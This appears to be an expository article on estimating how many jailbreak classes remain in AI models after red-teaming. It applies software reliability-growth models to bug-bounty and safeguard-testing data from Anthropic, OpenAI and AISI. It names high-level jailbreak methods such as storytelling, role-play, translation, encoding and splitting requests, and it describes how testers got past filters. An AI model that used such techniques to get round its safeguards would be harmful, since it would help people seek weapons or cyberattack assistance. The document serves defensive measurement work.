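# Estimating how many jailbreak classes remain after red-teaming: geometric reliability models and where their independence assumption fails

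## Background: red-teaming, jailbreak classes and reliability growth

A jailbreak is an input or strategy that gets an AI model to give help that its safeguards should prevent. Safeguards are the technical measures a developer uses to keep a model from assisting with, for example, weapons or cyberattacks. They include training the model to refuse, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitors that check the model's reasoning. Red-teaming is the deliberate search for jailbreaks, usually with the developer's consent, so that the developer can fix them before someone uses them to do harm. Estimating how many jailbreaks such a search has missed is a statistical problem. Software engineers have worked since the 1970s on the similar problem of estimating how many bugs remain in a program, given the failures seen so far.

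A jailbreak class is a set of jailbreaks that count as one discovery because they share a method or a fix, though each testing programme defines the boundaries of a class in its own way. For example, a tester finds that a model refuses a question about making a poison but answers it when it is part of a story. The developer then trains its filters on many such stories. After this patch (any change that closes a known gap), the trick fails in every wording the tester can think of, so the tester has to find a different trick. All the story versions belong to one class.

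Developers look hardest for universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most or all harmful requests in a domain. Many pay outsiders to find them through bug bounties. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards to $50,000 and turned a time-limited bounty into a standing private programme (OpenAI, 2026). Developers then patch the jailbreaks that are found. OpenAI extended GPT-5.6's safeguards to cover universal jailbreaks found by automated red-teaming, and before releasing GPT-6 Astra it retried the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to make sure they still failed.

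Some months into such a campaign, new finds usually become rare. Before the June 2026 launch of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic and outside testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. Anthropic reported that none of them had found a universal jailbreak. A public bounty on the same model drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. According to SC Media, it produced two jailbreaks, each working only on a particular task.

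When testers stop finding new kinds of jailbreak, the safeguards may have few holes left, or the testers may be tired, out of ideas or busy with another model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a misleading lull. For a week in February 2025, the company let the public attack a model behind a new set of filters and asked participants to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

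AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran the same automated attacks against four leading models and found no universal jailbreaks in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) cautions that this is "not a certificate of safety", since the result covers only the attacks FAR.AI ran.

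### Faults, failures and repairs

The vocabulary for this problem comes from engineering. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service, and a fault as the defect that causes it. A fault can lie dormant until something activates it. For example, a payroll program that mishandles 29 February contains the fault from the day somebody writes it, but fails only when that date arrives. Testers observe failures but have to infer dormant faults, which is why it is hard to count the faults that remain.

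Repairing faults makes failures rarer. Engineers call this reliability growth, and reliability-growth models describe it statistically. *Reliability growth models* (Sommerville, 2008) traces the simplest one, a step function, to Jelinski and Moranda in 1972. It assumes that every repair works and lowers the failure rate by the same amount, so the time between failures increases.

Sommerville also explains why real programs depart from the staircase. Some repairs do not work, and some introduce a new fault that causes more failures than the old one did, so a new version can be less reliable than the last. Faults also differ greatly in how often they cause failures. The frequent ones surface early, so early repairs improve reliability much more than later ones. Geometric models capture these diminishing gains by assuming that each fix cuts the failure rate by the same proportion, which makes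 the steps shrink as testing goes on.

### From running time to search effort

In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) asked whether the same reasoning could apply to attacks as well as accidents. They treated a security vulnerability as the counterpart of a software fault, and a breach as the counterpart of a failure.

| Software reliability | Computer security | Red-teaming of AI models |
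|---|---|---|
| Fault | Vulnerability | Jailbreak class |
| Failure | Security breach | Successful attack |
| Running time | Attacker's effort | Search effort, in hours or queries |
| Users and their inputs | Attackers and their methods, plus normal use | Red-teamers and their methods |
| Repair | Removal of the vulnerability | Patch |

In this picture, a fault is a region in the space of all possible inputs, and the program fails whenever an input lands in it. A jailbreak class is likewise a region in the space of all possible conversations with a model. How often people land there depends on the region's size and on where they are looking. Littlewood and colleagues therefore insist that a security figure always describes a system together with its attackers. Within one model, the figure also depends on the topic. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, published by FAR.AI, the speaker's team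 needed about five hours to jailbreak a model on a narrow set of biological misuse requests that its developer had chosen to defend, and about ten minutes on other harmful requests.

Running time is the hardest entry to translate. Software can fail from its own faults whenever it runs, but a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. Littlewood and colleagues replaced time with the attacker's effort, which includes money, elapsed time, skill and even practice on an entirely different system. Such practice matters for red-teaming because a tester may have years of experience with other models, and a log of hours won't include that effort.

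Researchers now measure effort in several units. AISI uses expert time, and FAR.AI uses the dollars an attacker would have to spend. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) plots the probability of having found a jailbreak against the number of attack strategies tried, so a steeper curve means a more fragile system.

The discovery rate is the number of new jailbreak classes found per unit of search effort. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses nearly the same definition, unique validated vulnerabilities per unit of time. It matters that only unique vulnerabilities count. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a vulnerability left open may allow many further breaches with little effort once an attacker knows about it, and that those breaches arrive in clusters. A tester with one working jailbreak can produce fifty more successful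 attacks of the same class in an afternoon, and none of them adds to the discovery rate.

### What a constant rate implies

Suppose that testers find new classes at a steady 0.1 per hour. The mean wait for the next find is then 1/0.1, or 10 hours. Individual waits scatter widely around that mean. If every short stretch of searching has the same small chance of success, whatever happened before, the wait T follows an exponential distribution:

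P(T > t) = exp(−λt)

where λ is the discovery rate and t the hours of searching. At λ = 0.1, half of all waits end within about 7 hours, 37% last longer than 10 hours, and 5% last longer than 30.

The process is memoryless. After 20 hours without a discovery, the expected further wait is still 10 hours, because neither the system nor the search has changed. A long wait is informative only because the true rate is unknown, as it always is in practice. Long waits are more likely when the rate is low, so observing one shifts belief towards lower rates.

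This partly answers the puzzle of the quiet month. If testers put in 160 hours at 0.1 finds an hour, the chance of finding nothing is about one in nine million, so a silent month would be strong evidence that the rate had fallen. If patches had cut the rate to 0.01, the chance of a silent month would be about 20%. But if the testers had lost interest and worked only 10 hours, the chance would be 37% at the old rate, with no improvement in the safeguards. We can distinguish these cases with a log of hours worked, but not from calendar time alone, provided that an hour of searching in the last week is as productive as an hour in the first.

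The same arithmetic can explain why Anthropic's public demo produced a universal jailbreak when an earlier bounty did not. In the bounty, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype of Anthropic's filters and found none. The demo produced one in about 3,700 hours. At a constant rate of one per 3,700 hours, a 3,000-hour search would find none about 44% of the time, so the filters need not have become weaker between the two. The comparison is loose because the demo covered only chemical weapons and asked eight questions, while the bounty asked ten.

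Attackers may not make discoveries at a constant rate. Littlewood and colleagues expected them to try their most promising ideas first, which would lower the rate even if nobody fixed anything, but also to learn from their failures, which would raise it. These effects might roughly cancel, and an owner who sees many small, separate attacks one after another might be justified in treating the total rate as constant. An exponential distribution also assumes that enough effort will eventually produce a breach, which may not be true.

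Such effects are hard to tell apart using only the dates of the finds, as the February 2025 demo shows. Anthropic did not change the filters during the week, so patching cannot explain the timing. Participants may have learned as they went, and the cash prizes Anthropic announced two days after the demo opened may have attracted more effort or better attackers.

Data on break-ins to ordinary computer systems give mixed support for modeling the times between breaches as exponential. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* used intrusion experiments to divide the process into a learning phase, a standard attack phase, and an innovative phase in which attackers have to invent something new. Successes were expected mostly in the standard phase, where the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution. *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required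 to Compromise a Computer System* (2014) used a later and larger dataset and found that a log-normal distribution, which allows for more very long waits, fit the times between intrusions significantly better. The exponential distribution is therefore best treated as a starting point, and forecasts based on it need to be checked against observed data.

### How many, how soon, how harmful

When people discuss the jailbreak classes that remain after red-teaming, they tend to mix up three questions: how many there are, how soon someone will find the next one, and how much harm they could do. Reliability engineers treat these separately. Avižienis and colleagues define fault forecasting as estimating the present number of faults, their future incidence and their likely consequences.

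Two models can have the same discovery rate but very different numbers of jailbreak classes remaining. One model might have a single remaining class, which testers would find at a rate of 0.1 an hour, while another has 100, each found at 0.001 an hour. If the classes do not affect one another, their rates add up, so the second model also has a total rate of 0.1 an hour. The mean wait for the first find is 10 hours in both cases, and measuring that wait cannot distinguish the models. After the first fix, the first model has no classes left, while the second has 99 and a mean wait of 10.1 hours. Estimating the number remaining therefore requires a sequence of finds and fixes, because only the change in rate after each fix distinguishes the two cases.

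Much of the published evidence covers only how quickly red-teamers find a jailbreak. AISI reports that finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert effort on one model as on another released six months earlier. That is a large gain for defenders, but almost any number of jailbreak classes could remain. AISI also cautions that a model's compliance with a harmful request may not indicate risk, because the answer may be wrong or useless to a novice.

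A jailbreak's harm needs to be measured separately from how easily it is discovered. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one below. It combines four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The last score depends partly on how quickly an attacker could obtain the jailbreak, so the scale does not wholly separate harm from ease of discovery.

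The severity of the same jailbreak can also change over time. One of Anthropic's examples is a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, before other tools could detect the flaw, the jailbreak would have rated as serious. Today it would rate zero, because every scanner finds the flaw.

People who disagree about what counts as harmful will also disagree about how many jailbreaks have been found. Shortly after Fable 5 came out, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past its restrictions and posted screenshots. Anthropic told SecurityWeek (*Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*) that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems, because some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general, publicly available information. The incident therefore adds to the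 count only under a looser definition of a jailbreak. Anthropic later reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but this is a statement about harm and leaves open how many less severe jailbreaks the model still has.

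## What red-team records count, and what published ones show

A discovery curve plots the number of jailbreak classes found against testing effort. To draw one, testers must decide when two successes belong to the same class, how to measure effort, and whether to patch each jailbreak immediately or leave the system unchanged until testing ends. Published records differ in these choices and sometimes omit them, so the same weeks of testing can make the search look nearly finished or barely started.

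### Same wording, same method or same fix

Suppose a team spends 40 hours attacking a frozen target, meaning a system that its developer does not patch during testing. The team logs 12 successful attacks, each worded differently.

| Method | Hours at which it succeeded | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a story | 2, 3, 6, 15 | Make-believe filter |
| Playing a role | 9, 31 | Make-believe filter |
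| Translating the request | 5, 11, 19 | Plain-text filter |
| Encoding the request | 14, 38 | Plain-text filter |
| Splitting the request into pieces | 26 | Plain-text filter |

In this invented log, the make-believe filter detects harmful requests inside imaginary settings, and the plain-text filter turns a conversation back into ordinary English before classifying it. The team has found 12 classes if each wording counts as one, five if each method counts as one, and two if successes that share a fix count as one.

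The counting rule also changes the shape of the discovery curve. The team found nine classes in the first 20 hours and three in the next 20 when classes were counted by wording, four and then one when counted by method, and two and then none when counted by fix. In the same log, the time since the last new class is two hours by wording, 14 hours by method and 35 hours by fix.

Counting by wording requires no judgement, but the total mostly reflects how many rewordings the testers were willing to try. Testers can count by method as soon as they find a jailbreak, but they may disagree about whether role-play is a separate method from storytelling. Counting by fix suits reliability-growth models best, because those models describe what happens after each repair, but nobody knows how much a fix covers until it is built. A narrow patch might block a single encoding, while one design change at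 Anthropic addressed two attack families.

Programmes also have to decide which vulnerabilities are in scope. During the first bounty on its Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic received a report that looked like a universal jailbreak. Its engineers traced the apparent jailbreak to a bug that let through up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after the output filter had flagged the answer. Although the distinction would not have mattered to an attacker, Anthropic left the report out of its count because the filter itself had worked.

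Classifying jailbreak tactics finely can produce thousands of categories. For *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), researchers collected nearly 17,000 adversarial prompts that ordinary people had sent to chatbots. They read about 200 by hand and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 then labelled the tactics in every prompt and proposed new ones where the existing definitions did not fit. The researchers grouped the resulting 105,438 labels into 5,688 clusters by the similarity of their definitions, because GPT-4 sometimes gave the same tactic very different names.

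The figure of 5,688 counts clusters of similar tactics, which is not the same as the number of ways to break a model. The average prompt combined about six tactics, many of them matters of style or formatting that would achieve little alone. The researchers also kept only prompts that had drawn a harmful answer from a small model with light safety training, which is a low bar. The total also depends on how similar two definitions must be to be merged. The researchers set that threshold at 0.75, and a lower one would have given fewer clusters.

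The overlap between the two chat collections is more informative. One produced 2,526 clusters and the other 3,903, but pooling them produced 5,688, about 740 fewer than the sum. If the clusters correspond across the collections, most tactics appeared in only one. The catalogue was probably far from complete at this level of detail.

### Hours and queries

The simplest way to measure effort is to ask testers how long they worked. People forget or round their hours, and some may exaggerate. Server logs record activity more reliably, but they don't include the time testers spend thinking.

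Anthropic combined the two sources in its first bounty. It divided the calendar into equal blocks and counted every block in which a participant sent at least one query. With half-hour blocks, for example, someone who sent queries at 10:05, 10:20 and 14:10 would get credit for one hour. Anthropic chose the block length that best matched the hours 69 participants had reported in a survey, then applied it to everyone. This gave an estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic cautions that the figure may be too high, since participants may have exaggerated their hours in the survey.

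Participants submitted 113 reports, of which 85 remained after Anthropic removed those that were invalid, off-topic or superseded. None of the 85 answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model, so the count of universal jailbreaks was zero. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that level. Counting those nine gives one find per 524 hours, with a range of 360 to 824 given the uncertainty in the hours. Nine may be too high, because when Anthropic examined the highest-scoring reports, it found that in many of them participants had exploited the grading, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by eliciting long answers that happened to contain the expected terms.

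The discovery rate can be positive even if red-teamers find nothing. Under the exponential model, a rate of about 3/t gives a 5% chance of finding nothing in t hours. After 4,720 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, Anthropic could rule out, at the 5% level, rates above roughly one per 1,600 hours. If the true effort was 3,242 hours, it could rule out only rates above roughly one per 1,100 hours.

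The count of zero universal jailbreaks in the bug bounty on Anthropic's first-generation filters is uncertain. The company's 2025 paper reports none, but *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a 2026 summary, reports one. The public demo that came after the paper did produce one, so the summary may have merged the demo with the bounty.

Queries are easier to count than hours, but the work behind each one varies, since a script can send thousands overnight while a skilled attacker may spend an afternoon on ten. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the successor paper Anthropic published in January 2026, reports a final campaign of about 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours. That is one query every 32 seconds, which suggests a good deal of automation. Anthropic estimated the hours using five-minute blocks, so they may not be comparable with the 4,720 hours of the first bounty.

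In the successor paper, Anthropic also limited the count to users whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who might be using the programme for something other than red-teaming. This is a sensible way to remove unrelated traffic, but it could also exclude a careful attacker whom the classifiers rarely caught.

The discovery rate depends on the hours everyone spent searching, including those who found nothing. The one serious vulnerability in that final campaign took its finder 30 hours, but the programme as a whole spent 1,736. The rate is therefore one per 1,736 hours, and using the finder's time alone would overestimate it almost sixtyfold.

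Methods with the same budget can also differ greatly in how much they find. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* compared several methods on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. With equal budgets, human experts found 12 vulnerabilities, a template-based attack found 18, an earlier automated method found 23 and the paper's new system found 47. These vulnerabilities include failures other than jailbreaks, and only 12 of the 47 were novel attack patterns. The new system kept finding vulnerabilities after the other methods had levelled off. The experts' discovery curve would therefore have flattened because they ran out of ideas, while the model still had many vulnerabilities.

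### Patched and frozen targets

The invented log of 12 successes could only have come from a frozen target. If the developer had installed the filter against make-believe after the first success, at hour 2, the later stories and role-playing would have failed. A plain-text filter after hour 5 would have stopped the rest. The log would then contain two entries, plus any successes from the different ideas the testers would have tried in the remaining 35 hours.

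New classes become rarer in both kinds of test, but for different reasons. On a frozen target, testers keep finding classes they already know, so a smaller share of their successes are new, even if their overall success rate stays the same. On a patched target, each repair removes a class, so the overall success rate falls too. Reliability-growth models require records from patched targets because they estimate the effect of repairs. Records from frozen targets are better for learning how common each class is. In the invented log, stories succeeded four times and splitting the request succeeded once, a difference that immediate patching would have erased.

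Real campaigns often fall between the two. If a developer takes two weeks to patch a jailbreak, testers can repeat it in the meantime. An analyst who doesn't know the patch date then can't tell whether the repeats stopped because the fix worked or because the testers moved on. *Constitutional Classifiers++* does not state whether Anthropic patched jailbreaks during its campaigns.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that developers cannot patch jailbreaks in a model once they no longer host its weights. A released open-weight model therefore stays fixed, which makes it the best setting for counting repeats. However, users can remove the safeguards entirely, so jailbreaks of open-weight models are a poor guide to those of a well-defended commercial system.

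### An apparent decline at Anthropic

*Constitutional Classifiers++* contains the closest thing to a public series of jailbreak counts. Anthropic ran bounty campaigns against four versions of its filters and counted "high-risk vulnerabilities". It defines these as attacks that get the model to answer more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

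The last-generation system used one filter for the user's input and another for the model's output. The exchange classifier replaced both with a single filter that checks the question and answer together. The two-stage system screens every exchange with a filter that uses less compute and passes suspicious ones to a stronger filter. In the production system, the first stage is a probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity.

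| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The rate falls by almost three-quarters from the first row to the last, but the counts give that decline little support. The intervals are not in the paper and rest on the assumption that vulnerabilities turn up independently at a constant rate per query, so the number found follows a Poisson distribution. Under that assumption, a count of one is compatible with any expected count from 0.03 to 5.6, and the production system's interval therefore covers most of the last-generation system's.

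A direct comparison gives the same answer. The first and last campaigns together produced 14 vulnerabilities in 893,000 queries, 22% of which came from the last campaign. If the two systems were equally hard to break, each vulnerability would have a 22% chance of falling in the last campaign, and the chance of at most one of the 14 falling there would be about 15%. The same test gives about 25% for the drop from the last generation to the exchange classifier, which Anthropic describes as more than a twofold improvement.

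Pooling the three newer systems strengthens the case somewhat. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the last generation. If the underlying rates were the same, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 4.5% of the time. But that figure overstates the evidence, because the grouping was chosen after seeing the counts. It also doesn't support a continuing decline, because the three newer systems' results are too similar to one another. More testing would have helped. If the production campaign had run twice as many queries and found two vulnerabilities, that probability would have been about 5% for its comparison with the last generation.

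The counting rule could affect the results as much as chance does. The paper has no rule for merging attacks that share a method. If the 13 vulnerabilities in the last-generation system came from only six methods, its rate would be 0.0086 per thousand queries, slightly below the exchange classifier's. Merging might also reduce the later counts, but only a list of the attacks could show how many distinct methods there were.

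Anthropic also changed the test between campaigns. Beginning with the two-stage system, it replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their scoring guides, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. It paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions. It also let participants send queries without using credits. Some of these changes probably made attackers more productive. Removing the credit requirement, however, may have encouraged more low-effort attempts, which would lower the rate per query even if the filters were no better. The protected model changed too, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, although Anthropic argues that robustness depends mainly on the filters.

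Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out when such comparisons are legitimate. They write about attack success rates, the share of attempted attacks that work, but their conditions apply equally to discovery rates. Both tests must estimate the same quantity, which means using the same definition of success, the same mix of harmful requests and the same conditions for attackers. Each test must also measure that quantity accurately. They liken breaking the first condition to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. Adding patients would not make that trial valid, just as adding queries would not remove the effect of changing half the questions between tests.

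The newer filters may still be better. In a separate evaluation, Anthropic tested different designs under the same conditions on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, and a probe combined with a classifier let through fewer attacks than either did alone. But that evaluation covered only attacks people had already invented, so it doesn't address the undiscovered attacks that a discovery curve is about.

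A geometric fit to the four rates multiplies the rate by about 0.65 at each step, but the 95% interval for that factor runs from roughly 0.19 to 1.2, so the data are consistent with anything from a steep fall at each step to an increase. The more fundamental problem is that each step in this series is a new system given a new test, while a reliability-growth model assumes one system that changes only because its developer repairs what testers find.

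The count of universal jailbreaks is even smaller. Four attacks on the last-generation system got answers to all eight questions, as did one on the exchange classifier. No attack in the later bounties did, although outside experts found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system. Anthropic also reports that system's bounty result against a stricter standard, which requires answers about as detailed as an unguarded model's and so makes a count of zero more likely.

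The hours spent on these finds give yet another ranking. The four universal jailbreaks of the last-generation system took an average of 27 self-reported hours, while the one for the exchange classifier took 100. High-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage system took 33 hours on average, and the single one in the production system took 30. The exchange classifier therefore looks hardest to break by hours, although the production system looks hardest by queries. Anthropic prefers the rate per query because the other measures depend more on how much testing each system received. For example, the fastest of 13 finds will usually be faster than the only find in a smaller campaign, even if the systems are equally strong.

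### Time to the first jailbreak

Some testers record only how long it takes to break a system once. The UK AI Security Institute's team needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one system and more than seven hours in another released six months later, which the institute describes as a fortyfold increase in expert effort.

The two times measure different kinds of work, because the team applied an already public attack in the first case and had to develop a new one in the second. In *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies calls the time needed to attack a model "a pretty rough metric". Davies also says this time varies widely between companies at a single point in time, from about 30 minutes for some of the latest models to about five hours for others. A trend drawn through two systems can therefore depend heavily on which two the tester picks.

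Each system also has only one observation. If waits are exponentially distributed and two systems are equally hard to break, the chance that the second wait will be at least r times the first is 1/(1 + r). Seven hours is 42 times 10 minutes, so a gap this large would occur by luck about 2% of the time. The institute has good reasons to believe the improvement is real, including the extra layers of safeguards that companies had installed, but the ratio of two single waits could be far from the true ratio of discovery rates.

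*Helpful to a Fault* makes the same kind of measurement many times. Its automated attacker takes a harmful task, devises a plan for getting an AI agent to carry it out, and pursues the plan for up to ten turns of conversation. If the plan fails, the attacker tries another, up to ten plans in all. The experiment covers 44 tasks, each worded in four ways, which makes 176 cases.

Let S be the number of the first plan that succeeds. The discovery curve is then

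D(s) = P(S ≤ s)

or the probability that the attacker has broken the model by plan s. Cases in which all ten plans fail still contribute information, since they show that S is greater than ten. Statisticians call such observations censored, and medical researchers handle them in the same way when patients are still alive at the end of a trial.

Adding up D(s) from s = 1 to 10 gives a single score that is higher when the attacker succeeds earlier. If two models each fail in 60% of cases, but one always fails at the first plan and the other only at the tenth, their scores are 6 (10 × 0.6) and 0.6. A table of success rates would show these models as equal, even though the second takes far more effort to break. The models actually tested also differed in their overall success rates. In English, without hints about which software tools to use, the attacker succeeded within ten plans in 83% of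 cases against Qwen3-Next and 26% against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These curves flatten as the number of plans increases, which can happen without any patching, even when the model stays just as vulnerable. Suppose each new plan has a 50% chance of success on half the tasks and a 2% chance on the other half. The first plan succeeds 26% of the time. By the sixth, most of the easy tasks have dropped out, so the chance of success on a remaining task is below 4%.

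A more basic limitation for counting classes is that the attacker stops working on a case after its first success. One case might have a single working plan and another 50, but both would add the same point to the curve. To count classes, the attacker would have to continue after each success and look for something different.

*WildTeaming at Scale* includes a small test of this kind. Automated attackers got 30 attempts at each harmful request, and the researchers measured how often they found one, two, three, four or five distinct attacks. Two attacks counted as distinct if their text similarity was below 0.75, which is again a fine rule. Against Vicuna-7B, a small open model, the WildTeaming method found at least one attack for 93% of requests, and an earlier method called PAIR did so for 94%. Averaged over the targets of one to five distinct attacks, WildTeaming's success rate was 88%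 and PAIR's was 60%. A third method, AutoDAN, found at least one attack for 89% of requests but averaged only 19% across the five targets, close to the 20% that an attacker would score if it always found one attack and never a second.

In a real campaign, a developer who saw AutoDAN find one attack per request and then nothing more might wrongly conclude that each request had only one weak point. WildTeaming found several attacks per request on the same model in the same number of attempts.

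### The missing discovery curve

No published study appears to fit a geometric reliability-growth model to counts of jailbreak classes. The closest work concerns other quantities or kinds of failure.

*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) examines how a catalogue of a language model's ordinary mistakes grows as people observe more of them. It argues that a small number of patterns account for most failures, and proposes a limit on how quickly the catalogue can grow. The evidence available to test that limit gives only the number of patterns named by the end of a study, so it doesn't show whether the last hundred failures added ten patterns or none. According to the paper, the missing test would take samples of different sizes from a single fixed deployment and count the patterns in each.

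In the invented log, for example, a random half of the 12 successes would contain 3.9 of the five methods on average, so the other half would add only 1.1. Anyone can calculate this from a list of the successes and their methods, even without knowing their order, but not from the total of five methods alone.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) puts an upper bound on how likely a user is to encounter a fault that testing missed, but not on the number of faults. Similarly, a discovery rate alone does not determine the number of jailbreak classes.

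An analyst fitting a geometric model would need the effort spent between successive finds on one system, a consistent rule for grouping the finds, and the date of every patch. Developers may already have much of this data. Since the two-stage campaign, Anthropic has required bounty participants to document how they developed each attack and estimate how long it took. Its paper gives the totals and some average times, but not the order of the finds.

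## The geometric model: from shrinking rates to a discovery curve

Even with a complete log of finds, effort and patches, an analyst needs a rule for how the discovery rate changes after each fix. In the simplest rule, the rate falls by the same amount each time. Jelinski and Moranda proposed it in *Software Reliability Research* (1972) while working for the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas. *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation* (Farr, 1983) reports that they applied it to Navy software and to parts of the Apollo program.

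### Equal faults and a finite total

Suppose a system starts with N jailbreak classes, and testers find each of them at the same rate φ per hour. If the classes do not affect one another, their rates add up to Nφ. Each fix removes one class, so N − i + 1 classes remain before the i-th find, and the discovery rate is

λᵢ = φ(N − i + 1)

With N = 5 and φ = 0.02, testers initially find classes at a rate of 0.1 an hour. Each fix lowers the rate by 0.02, and the fifth brings it to zero. The time to find each class follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/λᵢ, so the first class takes 10 hours on average and the last takes 50.

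This model has a finite total, N, that an analyst can estimate. The rate falls linearly with the number of fixes and reaches zero at N, so a rate of 0.1 before any fix and 0.06 after two implies five classes. In practice, the analyst has to infer the rates from a few scattered waits between discoveries, which makes the estimate much less certain than this example suggests.

The model's weak point is its assumption that all classes are equally easy to find, whether anyone would try them in the first hour or an expert would need weeks to develop them. Easy classes tend to be found first, so the rate drops steeply at the start. A straight line drawn through that early drop reaches zero too soon, which makes the estimate of N too low.

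### Each fix removes a fixed share

In 1975 Moranda replaced the equal steps with shrinking ones, a change that Boland and Singh (2003), in *A birth-process approach to Moranda's geometric software-reliability model*, describe as a response to objections to the earlier model. The discovery rate before the i-th find becomes

λᵢ = D k^(i−1)

where D is the rate at the start and k is the decay factor, between 0 and 1. The waits are again exponential, and each is independent of the others. The software literature calls this the geometric de-eutrophication model. Eutrophication is the choking of a lake by algae, so the name likens debugging to cleaning the water.

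The table compares the two models. Both start at 0.1 finds an hour and fall to 0.08 after one fix.

| Classes fixed | Equal faults: rate per hour | Mean wait (hours) | Geometric, k = 0.8: rate per hour | Mean wait (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 10.0 | 0.100 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 0.080 | 12.5 | 0.080 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 0.060 | 16.7 | 0.064 | 15.6 |
| 3 | 0.040 | 25.0 | 0.051 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 0.020 | 50.0 | 0.041 | 24.4 |
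| 5 | 0 | no more finds | 0.033 | 30.5 |

After two fixes, the two models' mean waits for the next find differ by about an hour, too little to detect in a real log. After five fixes, one model has no classes left, while the other still predicts a find about every 30 hours.

The shape of the geometric discovery curve follows from the waits. The mean wait for the i-th find is 1/(D k^(i−1)), so each mean wait is 1/k times the one before, or 25% longer when k = 0.8. Adding up the first n mean waits gives the expected effort needed to reach the n-th find:

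E[Sₙ] = (1/D)(1 + 1/k + … + 1/k^(n−1)) = k(k^(−n) − 1) / (D(1 − k))

In the example this comes to 40 × (1.25ⁿ − 1) hours. Five classes take 82 hours on average, ten take 333 and twenty take about 3,400. Effort grows exponentially with the number of finds, so the number of finds grows roughly with the logarithm of effort. Solving for n gives the approximate number of classes found after t hours:

n(t) ≈ ln(1 + Dt(1 − k)/k) / ln(1/k)

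At k = 0.8, doubling the effort adds about three classes, whether testers go from 300 hours to 600 or from 3,000 to 6,000. The curve seems to level off when plotted against hours, but it keeps rising, and on a logarithmic hours axis it soon becomes a straight line.

The formula is approximate because the expected time to the n-th find is not quite the time at which the expected count equals n. Boland and Singh found that the approximations other researchers had used could be far off for some rates, and they derived exact expressions. For k = 0.8, the formula above is only about a quarter of a class too high in the long run. Vasanthi and Arulmozhi, in *Reliability Computation of Moranda's Geometric Software Reliability Model*, give a step-by-step way to calculate the probability of exactly n finds by a given time. Both papers treat the count as a pure birth process, which can only go up. In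 Moranda's model, the chance of the next find depends only on how many classes have been found, not on which ones.

### A total that never arrives

The discovery rate D k^(i−1) stays above zero however many classes the developer fixes, so testers who search long enough will always find another. The expected number of finds therefore has no upper limit. *Software Reliability Theory* (Lyu, 2002) uses this property to divide reliability models into finite-failure and infinite-failure types, and Moranda's model is the infinite type. Under this model, the total number of jailbreak classes remaining is always infinite, whatever the data.

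Farr points out that the model can still yield a "purity level", the share of the original discovery rate that fixes have removed:

purity after n fixes = 1 − kⁿ

After ten fixes at k = 0.8, the purity level is 89%, which means that the next find will take about nine times as long as the first. It does not mean that testers have found 89% of the classes.

To get a residual count, the analyst has to add a cut-off. The analyst can set a floor rate and ignore any finds after the system's rate drops below it. In the example, testers make 21 finds before the rate drops below one per 1,000 hours. The analyst can instead set a search horizon, such as the next 2,000 hours of testing, and forecast the number of new finds within it. Either method gives a finite count, but the count depends on the cut-off chosen. At k = 0.8, lowering the floor tenfold adds about ten classes without any new evidence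 about the system.

A language model with a fixed input limit can receive only finitely many different inputs, so it cannot have infinitely many jailbreak classes. Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, shows why this matters little in practice. He treats an infinite model as a convenient approximation to a system with many faults, and finds that data from a limited period cannot sharply distinguish finite from infinite models. An infinite model can even fit data from a finite system better than the finite model that generated them.

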